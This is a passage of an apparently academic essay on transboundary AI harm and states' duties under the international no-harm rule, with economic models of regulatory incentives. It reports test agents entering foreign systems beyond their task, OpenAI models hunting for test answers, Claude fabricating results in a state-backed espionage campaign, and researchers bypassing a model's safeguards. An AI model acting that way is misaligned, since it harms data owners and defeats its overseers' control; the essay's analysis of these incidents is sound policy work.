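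Publishing a model's weights is dangerous because the developer loses control of the model, but many users want open weights for that same reason. They can keep their data local, and no supplier can alter the model or take it away. In June 2026, an American export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, which gave countries without leading developers reason to care about this. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. A duty that made open release impossible would protect people abroad from one danger but make them more dependent on a foreign company and its government.

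Developers can also take precautions without keeping the weights secret. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the precaution. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and even the restricted model did better than its predecessor. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

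### Stolen and copied weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the same access as if the developer had published them, but the rest of the world gets no warning. Government testers can examine a published model and tell hospitals and banks what to expect. If a model is stolen, even its developer may not know that a copy exists. However, a thief may prefer to keep the weights secret, so the model would spread to one new holder rather than thousands.

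The best-known losses of model weights so far have been leaks by people with permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not recover copies already made. Less than a year later Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

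Cathedral, an American start-up, recently used AI agents to break into Anthropic's systems and reported the results through a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days without success before the agents got in. The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems and exposed some customers' contact details. Anthropic said that they had not accessed its source code or model weights, and that it had shut them out the same day. The episode shows that a small team with good agents can get into a leading developer's office systems, but not that the same team could have stolen the weights.

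A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on many of its answers, a technique called distillation. The developer may notice the unusual volume of requests and close the accounts, but it cannot take back the answers. The new model does not automatically have the original's safeguards, and its maker may live in a country that the developer refuses to serve.

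### Remote access through an API

A developer can cut off an attacker who uses its model through an API, but only after someone at the company notices the misuse.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

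Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. It looked for weak points, tested stolen passwords and sorted what it found, often for several targets at once. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one case the model spent two to six hours copying and sorting a company's database, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

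The model also fabricated results, including passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The percentages are the company's estimates from its own records, which cover only what the group did with Claude.

The campaign is good evidence that this channel carries harm across borders. The attackers worked for China, the developer was American, and the victims were in several countries, so it involved more countries than the usual picture of a home state and an affected state. A government can block an API to protect its people from harm caused by its own residents' use of the model. But blocking Claude in a victim's country would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the attackers were not there. Anthropic's policy of not selling access to Claude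 in China did not stop them either.

Three parties could have stopped the hacking group GTG-1002: Anthropic, the American government acting through Anthropic, and China. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them, then notified victims and the authorities. The bans ended the group's access through those accounts but did not recover the stolen data, and the group could in principle have switched to another company's model or an open-weight one.

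API access leaves the best evidence of the four channels, because the developer has a record of who asked for what. But a victim abroad normally sees only the intrusion, unless the developer investigates and chooses to say that a particular model was involved.

### Agents on foreign systems

Agents can cause harm across borders without anyone intending it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell whose model it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that the system was running its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and that they had been searching for the solutions to the test.

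Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, calls the harm "non-catastrophic" and says money can compensate for it. The agents reached limited internal datasets and service credentials, and the clean-up may be costly. Both companies are American, so the intrusion is not a clear case of transboundary harm. But it supports Chesterman's worry about attribution, because Hugging Face had thousands of log entries and still did not know which country the attack came from until OpenAI came forward.

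Weil disagrees with Woodward and Rogoyski about how much OpenAI could have done, which matters for premise 3, that developers can reduce the risk at reasonable cost. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news reports that the models had "gone rogue". They think the models did what people had told them to do, and that the people at OpenAI failed by disabling the safeguards and then not isolating the test properly. Weil finds the company's precautions "not obviously careless" and concludes that a serious risk remains even when developers take reasonable care. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right, better discipline would prevent most such accidents, and it would be worth requiring. On Weil's view such a requirement would help less, so he wants developers to pay for the harm however careful they were.

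Similar accidents reached India in October 2026. On the 15th, CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, announced that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. The records included personal data, according to The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*. None of the organisations had noticed, and in every case the developer found the intrusion and reported it voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026).

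An Indian official later named OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers and described the damage as relatively limited. The official's account, in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, shows how easily an agent can end up abroad. One agent was working with data from an American company that had used an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, for back-office work, and it moved from the data to systems linked to the Indian firm. Nobody had picked India as a target. These cases and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal are the clearest examples so far of an American developer's agent entering a foreign system without anyone's permission.

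An agent run by someone other than a large developer can cause the same trouble. Between 25 and 30 October 2026, a security researcher's AI tool entered the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company, and took customers' names, contact details and past sales conversations. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the company noticed only after the mass download finished. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident and reported deleting the data. A duty limited to developers of large models would not have covered this researcher.

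All these cases came to light because someone admitted them, so no one knows how many others there have been. Tests can measure how often AI agents take unsanctioned actions, at least under artificial conditions. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent of runs. This suggests that the incidents of 2026 weren't freak events, but it is a poor guide to how often agents leave their task in ordinary use, which depends on the work and on how closely people watch them.

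### One flaw in many countries

A French hospital, a Kenyan bank and an Indonesian ministry can all use the same general-purpose model at the same time, and any flaw in it is present in all three. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies used to build a separate AI system for each task but now adapt one existing model to many, often without knowing how its developer built it. The developer also may not know what they use it for.

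Sharing a model can leave the average loss unchanged and still make a disaster much more likely. In a hypothetical example, 100 organisations in 100 countries each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, so on average one fails each year. If each uses a different model and the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail together is effectively zero. If they all use the same model and the failure comes from a flaw that affects every user at once, the average is still one failure a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail together. Neighbours that would have lent each other engineers would then all need them at the same time.

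No AI flaw has yet caused large-scale harm in this way, but a flaw in ordinary software has. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

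When a developer fixes a flaw in a model served through an API, the fix reaches as widely as the flaw did. With open weights, each holder has to install the new version, and people who have built their own variants may never do so. A flaw in a shared model is therefore easier to fix when the developer keeps control of the model, though its effects are no less sudden.

Wang and colleagues argue that governments should regulate the uses of AI and their effects, because a model's danger depends on its use and rules for the model itself end up broad and shallow. This counts against placing duties on developers, and it is a fair point about many harms. A mistake in a children's story and the same mistake in a medical record call for different rules, and the country where the hospital operates can write the medical one. But a hospital regulator cannot correct the weights of a foreign model. If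 the same flaw appears in medicine, banking and public administration in dozens of countries, only the developer can remove it from the original model.

### What those exposed can do for themselves

Countries can act to protect themselves without waiting for developers. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and unchanged passwords. They judge that AI increases the use of existing gaps but does not yet create a way into well-maintained systems. CERT-In found the same in India, where the agents had used passwords and access keys that organisations had left exposed.

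This is the best evidence against premise 2. If an organisation could have kept the intruder out by storing its passwords properly, a critic may ask why a company in another country should carry the burden, especially since good security also stops attackers who don't use AI.

There are three reasons to think this answer will get worse with time, and the first is the low cost of attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the price of a full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65 in March 2026. At that price, an attacker can afford to try thousands of ways in, while defenders have to secure all of them.

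AI also speeds up attacks. CERT-In described criminals deliberately using freely available AI tools against Indian organisations for money. Attacks that had once taken days took a few hours, and victims who cleaned up badly were attacked again within days. None of the Indian organisations visited by the test agents detected anything, although the British centre had noted that AI attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect.

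AI may not remain limited to exploiting familiar weaknesses. Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model found, on its own, critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can use such a model too, and in the long run they may gain more from it than attackers, because a fix removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. But small firms and poor countries tend to install fixes late. They can protect themselves against much of what AI-assisted attackers do now, but they depend on developers to warn them about future attacks.

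### Observed harm and inferred catastrophe

Anthropic documented AI harm crossing borders in the case of GTG-1002, and the Indian government did so in the case of the test agents. Both cases involved theft or unauthorised reading of data in countries other than the developer's. It is less clear how much of the harm is due to AI. State-sponsored hackers broke into foreign networks long before they had Claude, and GTG-1002 might have got into some of the same places without it. The accidents in India are clearer evidence of harm due to AI, because those intrusions would not have happened without the agents.

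None of these incidents caused anything near mass death or very large economic loss, so the claim that catastrophic AI harm crosses borders is an inference. It combines two claims that deserve different degrees of confidence. The first is that a catastrophe, if it happened, would spread to other countries. This is close to certain for an engineered disease, which would spread on its own whatever part AI had played in making it, but an attack on one country's power grid might stay largely within that country. The second is that AI will cause or enable a catastrophe at all, and the evidence for this is thin.

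The most direct test, a randomised trial in biology, found no benefit from AI. In the trial, 153 people without laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks, some with help from AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This result counts against the fear that chatbots can already turn beginners into virologists. But with only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and the upper end would mean that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The trial is also weak evidence about newer models or people who already have some training.

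Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning goes slightly too far, because years without a catastrophe are evidence about the safety of the models available at the time, though only weak evidence about a model that can do things no earlier one could.

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore rests on trends: models are getting better at dangerous tasks, open models catch up with closed ones within months, and agents sometimes act on systems they weren't directed to. Weil asks readers to imagine that OpenAI's models had targeted critical infrastructure instead of a database of test answers. Nothing in the record shows that they would have succeeded, and the simulated networks on which such models do well have no defenders.

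How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the harm comes through weights, an API or an agent. If an agent or an API causes small harms first, the developer can learn from them and tighten its controls before a large one. It can't do this with published weights, because it can't recall them. But a developer that holds a model back for three months while others test it can still publish it afterwards. This is a reason to require testing before open release even while the catastrophe is only a forecast. The delay means that people who would have used the model well have to wait, and it adds little safety if a competitor in another country publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

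## Why national regulators may give foreign victims too little protection

The developer's home state can inspect a model before release and order the developer to wait, but its regulator answers to people at home. If the regulator weighs only their losses, it will tend to require less safety than the world as a whole would want. This is the main argument for premise 5, that national law alone will not secure enough care.

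### How much safety a home regulator would require

A small model with invented numbers shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose an AI disaster would do harm *H* of $100 billion, and a regulator can make developers spend *x* million dollars a year on safety. With no spending, the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Spending lowers that chance along the curve

*p(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/50)*

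so that each extra $1 million removes about 2 per cent of whatever risk is left. Let *s* be the share of the harm that falls at home. A regulator that cares only about its own residents chooses *x* to minimise

*x + s·p(x)·H*

which is the cost of safety plus the expected harm at home. In millions of dollars, that expected harm is 1,000·*s*·e^(−x/50), and the next million spent reduces it by about a fiftieth. The regulator stops when a fiftieth of the remaining harm at home equals $1 million, which gives *x* = 50·ln(20*s*). If the formula gives zero or less, the regulator spends nothing.

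| Share of harm at home (*s*) | Safety spending, $ million a year | Expected harm worldwide, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149.8 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 80.5 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1,000 |

The policy in the top row is also the best one for the world, since a regulator that counted everyone's losses would choose it. Compared with that policy, the one chosen by a regulator whose country bears a quarter of the harm saves that country about $32 million a year, counting both spending and expected harm. It also adds $112.5 million a year to foreigners' expected losses.

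Whenever the regulator requires any spending, it stops once its own residents' expected loss has fallen to $50 million. Expected harm worldwide is then $50 million/*s*, or 1/*s* times the optimal level. A bigger disaster (a larger *H*) makes the regulator require more spending but doesn't change this ratio. The ratio does depend on the assumed curve. If the probability were instead 0.01/(1 + *x*/50), the ratio would be 1/√*s*, and a regulator with a quarter of the harm at home would allow twice the optimal level of expected harm, not four times. Nobody knows the real curve for AI, so the model is more reliable on the direction of the error than on its size.

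When a precaution is all or nothing, a national regulator may not underprotect foreign victims at all. In the example under premise 3, a $50 million precaution prevented $100 million of expected loss. A world government would order it, and a national regulator counting only domestic losses would too if more than half of that loss fell at home.

Regulators sometimes openly ignore foreigners' losses. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped counting the worldwide damage from carbon dioxide and counted only the damage within the United States. Its estimate of the harm from one tonne fell from about $50 to about $7 at the same discount rate. But governments also worry about retaliation, trade and their reputation, so they usually give foreign victims some weight. Developers have their own reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, though a firm too small to pay for the harm it causes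 has less to fear from being sued.

### Precautions that depend on someone else's

The model has a single regulator, but in practice several countries have developers, and one country's carelessness can make another's precautions less worthwhile. Airlines faced this problem before AI developers did. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow airport inspected it. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, started from such cases to ask when a careful party should protect itself against risks that careless ones can pass on.

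Suppose two parties can each buy a precaution at cost *c*. A party without it has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* through its own carelessness, and it exposes the other party, protected or not, to a probability *q* of the same loss. A second disaster adds no damage. If the other party protects itself, the precaution is worth buying when *c* < *pL*. If the other party does not, the precaution is worth buying only when *c* < *pL*(1−*q*), because with probability *q* the other party's failure would have caused the loss anyway.

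Suppose *L* = 100, *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 35. Your expected cost is then:

| | The other protects | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| You protect | 35 | 65 |
| You do not | 40 | 58 |

If the other party protects, protecting costs you 35 and not protecting costs you 40, so you do better to protect. If the other party does not protect, protecting costs you 65 and not protecting costs you 58, so you do better not to. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore stable, although each party is 23 better off when both protect. A party that starts protecting while the other does not loses 7. A penalty of slightly more than 7 for not protecting would make protection worthwhile whatever the other party did, and nobody would end up paying it.

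This differs from the free-rider problem of collective security, in which each of fifty states did best by contributing nothing, regardless of what the others did. If the precaution cost 45 instead of 35, the two parties would face that problem, because each would still gain from joint protection but would also gain by cheating. At 35, a believable assurance that the other side will take care is enough for each to do the same. Which case AI is in matters a good deal, because governments can give assurances more easily than they can punish each other.

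More parties can make the problem much worse. Kunreuther and Heal found that in a computer network, where an intruder who enters through one machine can reach all the others, the incentive to protect your own machine shrinks towards nothing as the number of unprotected machines grows. With the numbers above and ten unprotected neighbours, the precaution would be worth buying only if it cost less than about 1.1. The problem is milder for airlines because a bomb can explode only once, so more airlines also means less chance that the bag reaches yours. A stolen model is like the network intruder because one copy can do damage in many countries.

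The model fits two countries that both have leading AI developers. Neither will be keen to pay for strict security in its own laboratories if an AI system from the other's laboratories would cause the same disaster. When the parties differ in size or exposure, precautions by one can sometimes lead the rest to take them too, and *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this tipping. The model is a poor fit for countries with no leading developers, such as Kenya or Australia. They have no laboratory precautions to offer in return for those of other countries, so mutual assurance cannot protect them unless the developers' home states have their own reasons to take care.

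### Weakest links and best shots

Whether one careless country can undo the efforts of the others depends on how those efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three cases. In the usual case, contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the lowest level of protection that anyone provides. For example, if each landowner maintains a stretch of sea wall, the whole town can flood when one owner lets his stretch sink. Under the best-shot rule, the highest level provided protects everyone, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone benefits from the best vaccine found.

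He found that weakest-link problems tend to produce less free riding than the usual case, because an owner who neglects his stretch of wall is flooded himself. In best-shot problems, each party hopes another will do the work, so the shortfall is worse. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed this pattern.

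That should reassure countries only if they are very similar. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that the weakest-link rule can produce the socially best level of care when the parties are identical. When they differ, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all, and reliability falls as more parties join. Governments differ about AI, and one that expects large gains from fast release, or doubts the danger, will set a low level of care.

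Publishing model weights is the clearest weakest-link case, because protection lasts only until the least careful developer publishes. Theft of weights is similar, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Misuse through an API is partly a weakest-link problem, since a banned customer can go to a laxer provider. But some customers will give up or make mistakes in the process, so each provider's checks do some good even if other providers are lax.

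Accidents by agents fit the ordinary additive case better, because a developer that contains its agents properly prevents their accidents whatever its rivals do. A home state that acts alone therefore protects foreigners from these accidents in proportion to the number of agents it controls, so the complaint that unilateral rules are pointless has little force here.

The best-shot rule applies mainly to defence. Once one institute has tested a published model, or one laboratory has found and repaired a flaw in widely used software, every country can use the result. UK AISI and CAISI paid for their assessment of Kimi K3, and hospitals in Peru could read it for free. In Varian's version, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the others benefit without contributing. That party still does less than would be best for everyone, because it considers only its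 own benefit.

### When self-interest is enough

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and produces about a quarter of its output, so the lower rows of the first table show roughly what its regulator would choose if harm were distributed in proportion to population or output. The regulator spent nothing when 5 per cent of the harm from a $100 billion disaster fell within its country, but a global catastrophe would be far larger. If *H* is $10 trillion and *s* is still 0.05, the same formula gives spending of about $230 million a year, which lowers the yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The best policy for the world would cost $380 million a year and lower it to 0.0005 per cent.

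Under the 1/*s* rule, expected harm is still twenty times the optimum, but the home state, acting in its own interest, has removed 99 per cent of the original risk. A critic of international duties can fairly say that a large home state does not need foreigners to tell it to prevent a disaster that would also kill its own citizens. The externality argument is strongest where the harm is moderate or would fall mostly abroad, for instance when criminals use a model against foreign hospitals that run old software.

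The American government did act quickly in June 2026, when it thought its own security was at stake. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*, the government had learnt that Amazon researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and make it look for software flaws. The Commerce Department then required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national, wherever they lived, access to Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It later trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

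Foreigners also benefited from that repair, and shared fixes of that sort weaken premise 5. But the government's order treated foreigners as the danger, and when the government eased the curbs on Mythos 5 on 26 June, a set of American organisations got the model back first.

### Rules that are too strict for the world

The June order also shows the opposite error. People abroad lose out when a dangerous model reaches them or a useful one doesn't, and a regulator who ignores foreigners ignores both losses. In a hypothetical case, delaying a model costs its users $400 million, including $100 million at home, and prevents $300 million of expected harm, including $180 million at home. The home regulator will order the delay because it prevents $180 million of harm at home at a cost of $100 million, even though the world as a whole ends up $100 million worse off.

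The first model assumed that the home state bears the whole cost of safety. If home residents bear only a share *t* of that cost and a share *s* of the harm, expected harm is *t*/*s* times the optimum. A country that bears a quarter of both therefore chooses as well as a world government would. It protects foreigners too little only if it bears a larger share of the cost than of the harm. That is plausible for the United States, since the leading companies' profits and jobs are largely American. A country that regulates foreign developers may well bear a larger share of the harm.

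Anthropic called the June order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. The company also said that several less capable models could find the same flaws and reproduce the same demonstration. If so, the order did little for safety, and users in every country lost access for more than two weeks. But Anthropic was losing money every day the models were off, and officials had to decide before they knew how much the bypass would reveal. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure, at first to partners the administration had approved.

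### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Fear of falling behind can weaken protection even if no company ever moves. CeSIA thinks this fear could start a race to the bottom in safety standards. In the first model, suppose the regulator believes that every dollar of required safety costs the country another dollar in lost business. It will then stop requiring more safety once its residents' expected loss falls to $100 million instead of $50 million, and expected harm worldwide doubles.

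The best data are on companies that kept products out of a market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the European Union and 7 per cent in Britain, relative to their release in the United States. Meta did so most often, with about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation.

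The rules responsible were mainly about personal data, especially its use in training. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delay, but its data could hardly have shown one. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act against general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, and include restricting access to a model and fining its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). GovAI's researchers also had to infer motives from public sources, and their report has not been formally peer reviewed.

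The delays look modest. In the clearest case, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, though programmers there could use it through the API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. John Lidiard, a co-author of the report, nevertheless told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should consider such delays when they design AI rules. That is reasonable advice, but a rule that really did prevent a catastrophe would easily justify a delay of some weeks.

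It can also be hard to say who caused a delay, because the company and the regulator each have good reason to blame the other. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and said that European officials had rejected its proposals for protecting users' data. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* quotes a Commission spokesman's reply that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He said Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months from its duty to let rival products work with its own.

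Withholding a product is also different from moving the work that creates the danger. Meta can keep a model out of France and still train it in the United States. There is much less evidence that developers leave countries because of strict safety rules, which is what would suggest a race to the bottom. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

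*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways companies might avoid the burdens of the EU AI Act while staying within its letter. One is to train models outside the EU, because it is unclear whether European copyright law covers training elsewhere. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. A leading developer would not notice €400,000, but might well move some work to avoid a 17 per cent increase. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote, and they rely heavily on examples from other industries.

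Work can also shift abroad without any company relocating, if customers turn to foreign suppliers. CeSIA cites American export controls on satellite technology in the 1990s, when the American share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade while China built up its own industry. But those controls stopped companies from selling abroad, whereas a safety rule lets them sell once they have met it. The comparison therefore fits the June order on Anthropic better than it fits a duty to test.

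A strict rule could still reduce total risk if some developers relocated. Suppose a rule halves the risk from each developer it covers, and a fifth of the work then moves to a country without such a rule. The remaining four-fifths carries 40 per cent of the original risk and the relocated work carries 20 per cent, so total risk falls by 40 per cent. The relocated work would have to become three times as dangerous to cancel the gain. This calculation suits accidents caused by AI agents, where risks add up, but not published model weights. If the developer that moves is the one that wants to release a dangerous model, people in the strict country can download it too, and their rule will have delayed the release only by the time the move took.

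## What states owe each other under international law

A state that lets its companies endanger people abroad may breach a duty to the countries where those people live, even if the arrangement suits its own voters. That duty comes from the no-harm rule, a part of customary international law. Customary rules arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and they bind even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. No single binding text sets out the no-harm rule, so lawyers work out what it covers from decisions in disputes over smoke, sea mines and river water.

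### From smelter smoke to the climate

In the 1920s a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, raised its chimneys to 409 feet to keep sulphurous smoke off nearby farms. The wind carried the smoke down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and forests. The company offered to buy the affected farms, but Washington did not let foreigners own land, and the two governments took over the dispute. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the end of 1931, and a three-member tribunal dealt with the rest. The United States claimed about $2 million. In 1938 the tribunal rejected a theory of "invisible injury" to plants for lack of proof and awarded $78,000.

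The tribunal's final decision, in 1941, held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" so as to injure another by fumes, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Lawyers still quote that sentence. The tribunal also set operating rules for the smelter, including sulphur limits that varied with the weather and the growing season. The case is a rather narrow precedent. Canada had already accepted responsibility, and the tribunal had no international case on air pollution to follow, so it relied on disputes between American states. The harm had also already happened, and everyone knew which smelter had caused it.

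In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The Court added that control of a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there.

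The International Court of Justice stated the rule more generally in a 1996 advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its answer, the Court recognised that every state has a general duty to keep the activities it governs or controls from damaging the environment elsewhere, including in areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. This duty covers much more than fumes, but it is still limited to environmental damage.

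In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, the Court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. If a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, the state must also make sure that somebody assesses the risk beforehand. This reasoning has mattered more than the remedy. Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river it shares with Argentina, although a 1975 treaty required it to inform the joint river commission first. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform but not its duty to protect the river. Argentina got a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly, and the one mill that had been built stayed open.

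In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court applied the rule to greenhouse gases, whose effects come from the emissions of all countries together. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only harm that passes directly from one country to another. It also listed factors for judging a state's diligence, including the probability and gravity of the harm, the available science and technology, international standards, and the state's own means. The Court held that diligence "should be determined objectively". A government therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that it honestly saw no danger, and it must seek out the information it needs.

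If courts applied this standard to AI, they would expect a lot from the United States and China, because both have ample means. They could also treat non-binding standards as evidence of what diligence requires, as the Court did for the climate. A testing practice that developers adopt voluntarily might then become part of a state's legal duty, which gives a reluctant government a reason not to endorse it. However, the Court called the climate standard "stringent" partly because scientists had established the danger beyond dispute, which they have not done for catastrophic AI risk.

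The opinion may matter most for what it implies about when a state becomes responsible. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a state can now be responsible for failing to take proper precautions "whether that act causes harm or not". Lawyers had long doubted this. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that the first official to draft rules on the subject for the International Law Commission would have given other states no right to bring a claim over a skipped precaution, and that his successor would have given them one only if harm followed. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter written in 2021, also hold that a breach arises only after harm.

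On Brunnée's reading, a state at risk could object to a neighbour's lack of controls, and demand them, before anyone was harmed. It would need to prove damage only if it wanted compensation. This matters for catastrophic risks, because a duty that a state could breach only after a catastrophe would do little to prevent one. Brunnée derives her reading from the rule's purpose, which is prevention, so her reasoning should apply outside climate law too. But the Court was writing about a danger that had already begun to do damage everywhere, and advisory opinions do not bind states. A government with a leading AI developer could decline to extend the point to AI without defying any judgment.

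### The 2001 articles as a test

From 1978 to 2001, the International Law Commission drew on such cases and the practice of governments to write articles on prevention. The General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's 2015 web page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on the articles, and governments have not concluded one since. The articles therefore bind states only where they restate customary law, and some of their detailed procedures probably go beyond it. They are still the best available checklist for an activity that no court has considered.

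One such activity would be an American company training a leading model at a data centre in the United States and letting agents based on it use the internet during training and testing. Another would be a company publishing the weights of a model that can attack weakly defended company networks when somebody directs it to.

| Element | Training run with internet-connected agents | Open-weight release |
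|---|---|---|
| Risk of significant harm | Likely for intrusions; disputed for a disaster | Disputed; depends on what the model adds to existing tools |
| Physical consequences | Met if an agent disables equipment; disputed if it only reads data | Disputed, and the weakest point |
| Origin under the state's jurisdiction or control | Met | Met for the release; disputed for later misuse |
| Appropriate measures | Containment and monitoring | Testing and a decision before release; their value is disputed |
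| Authorisation and assessment | Possible before the run, but new risks can appear during it | Possible, but only before release |
| Notification and consultation | Disputed; nobody knows which states the agents will reach | Disputed; almost every state may be affected |

The Commission defines significant harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property. Test agents have already read non-public data in Australia and India, so the risk of intrusion is not speculative, but it is less clear that reading the data did significant harm. A government could argue that many small intrusions together amount to significant harm, since the Court held in 2025 that states must consider cumulative effects. But the Court was considering greenhouse gases, which build up in one atmosphere whichever country emits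 them, whereas an intrusion in Canberra does not make one in Noida any worse.

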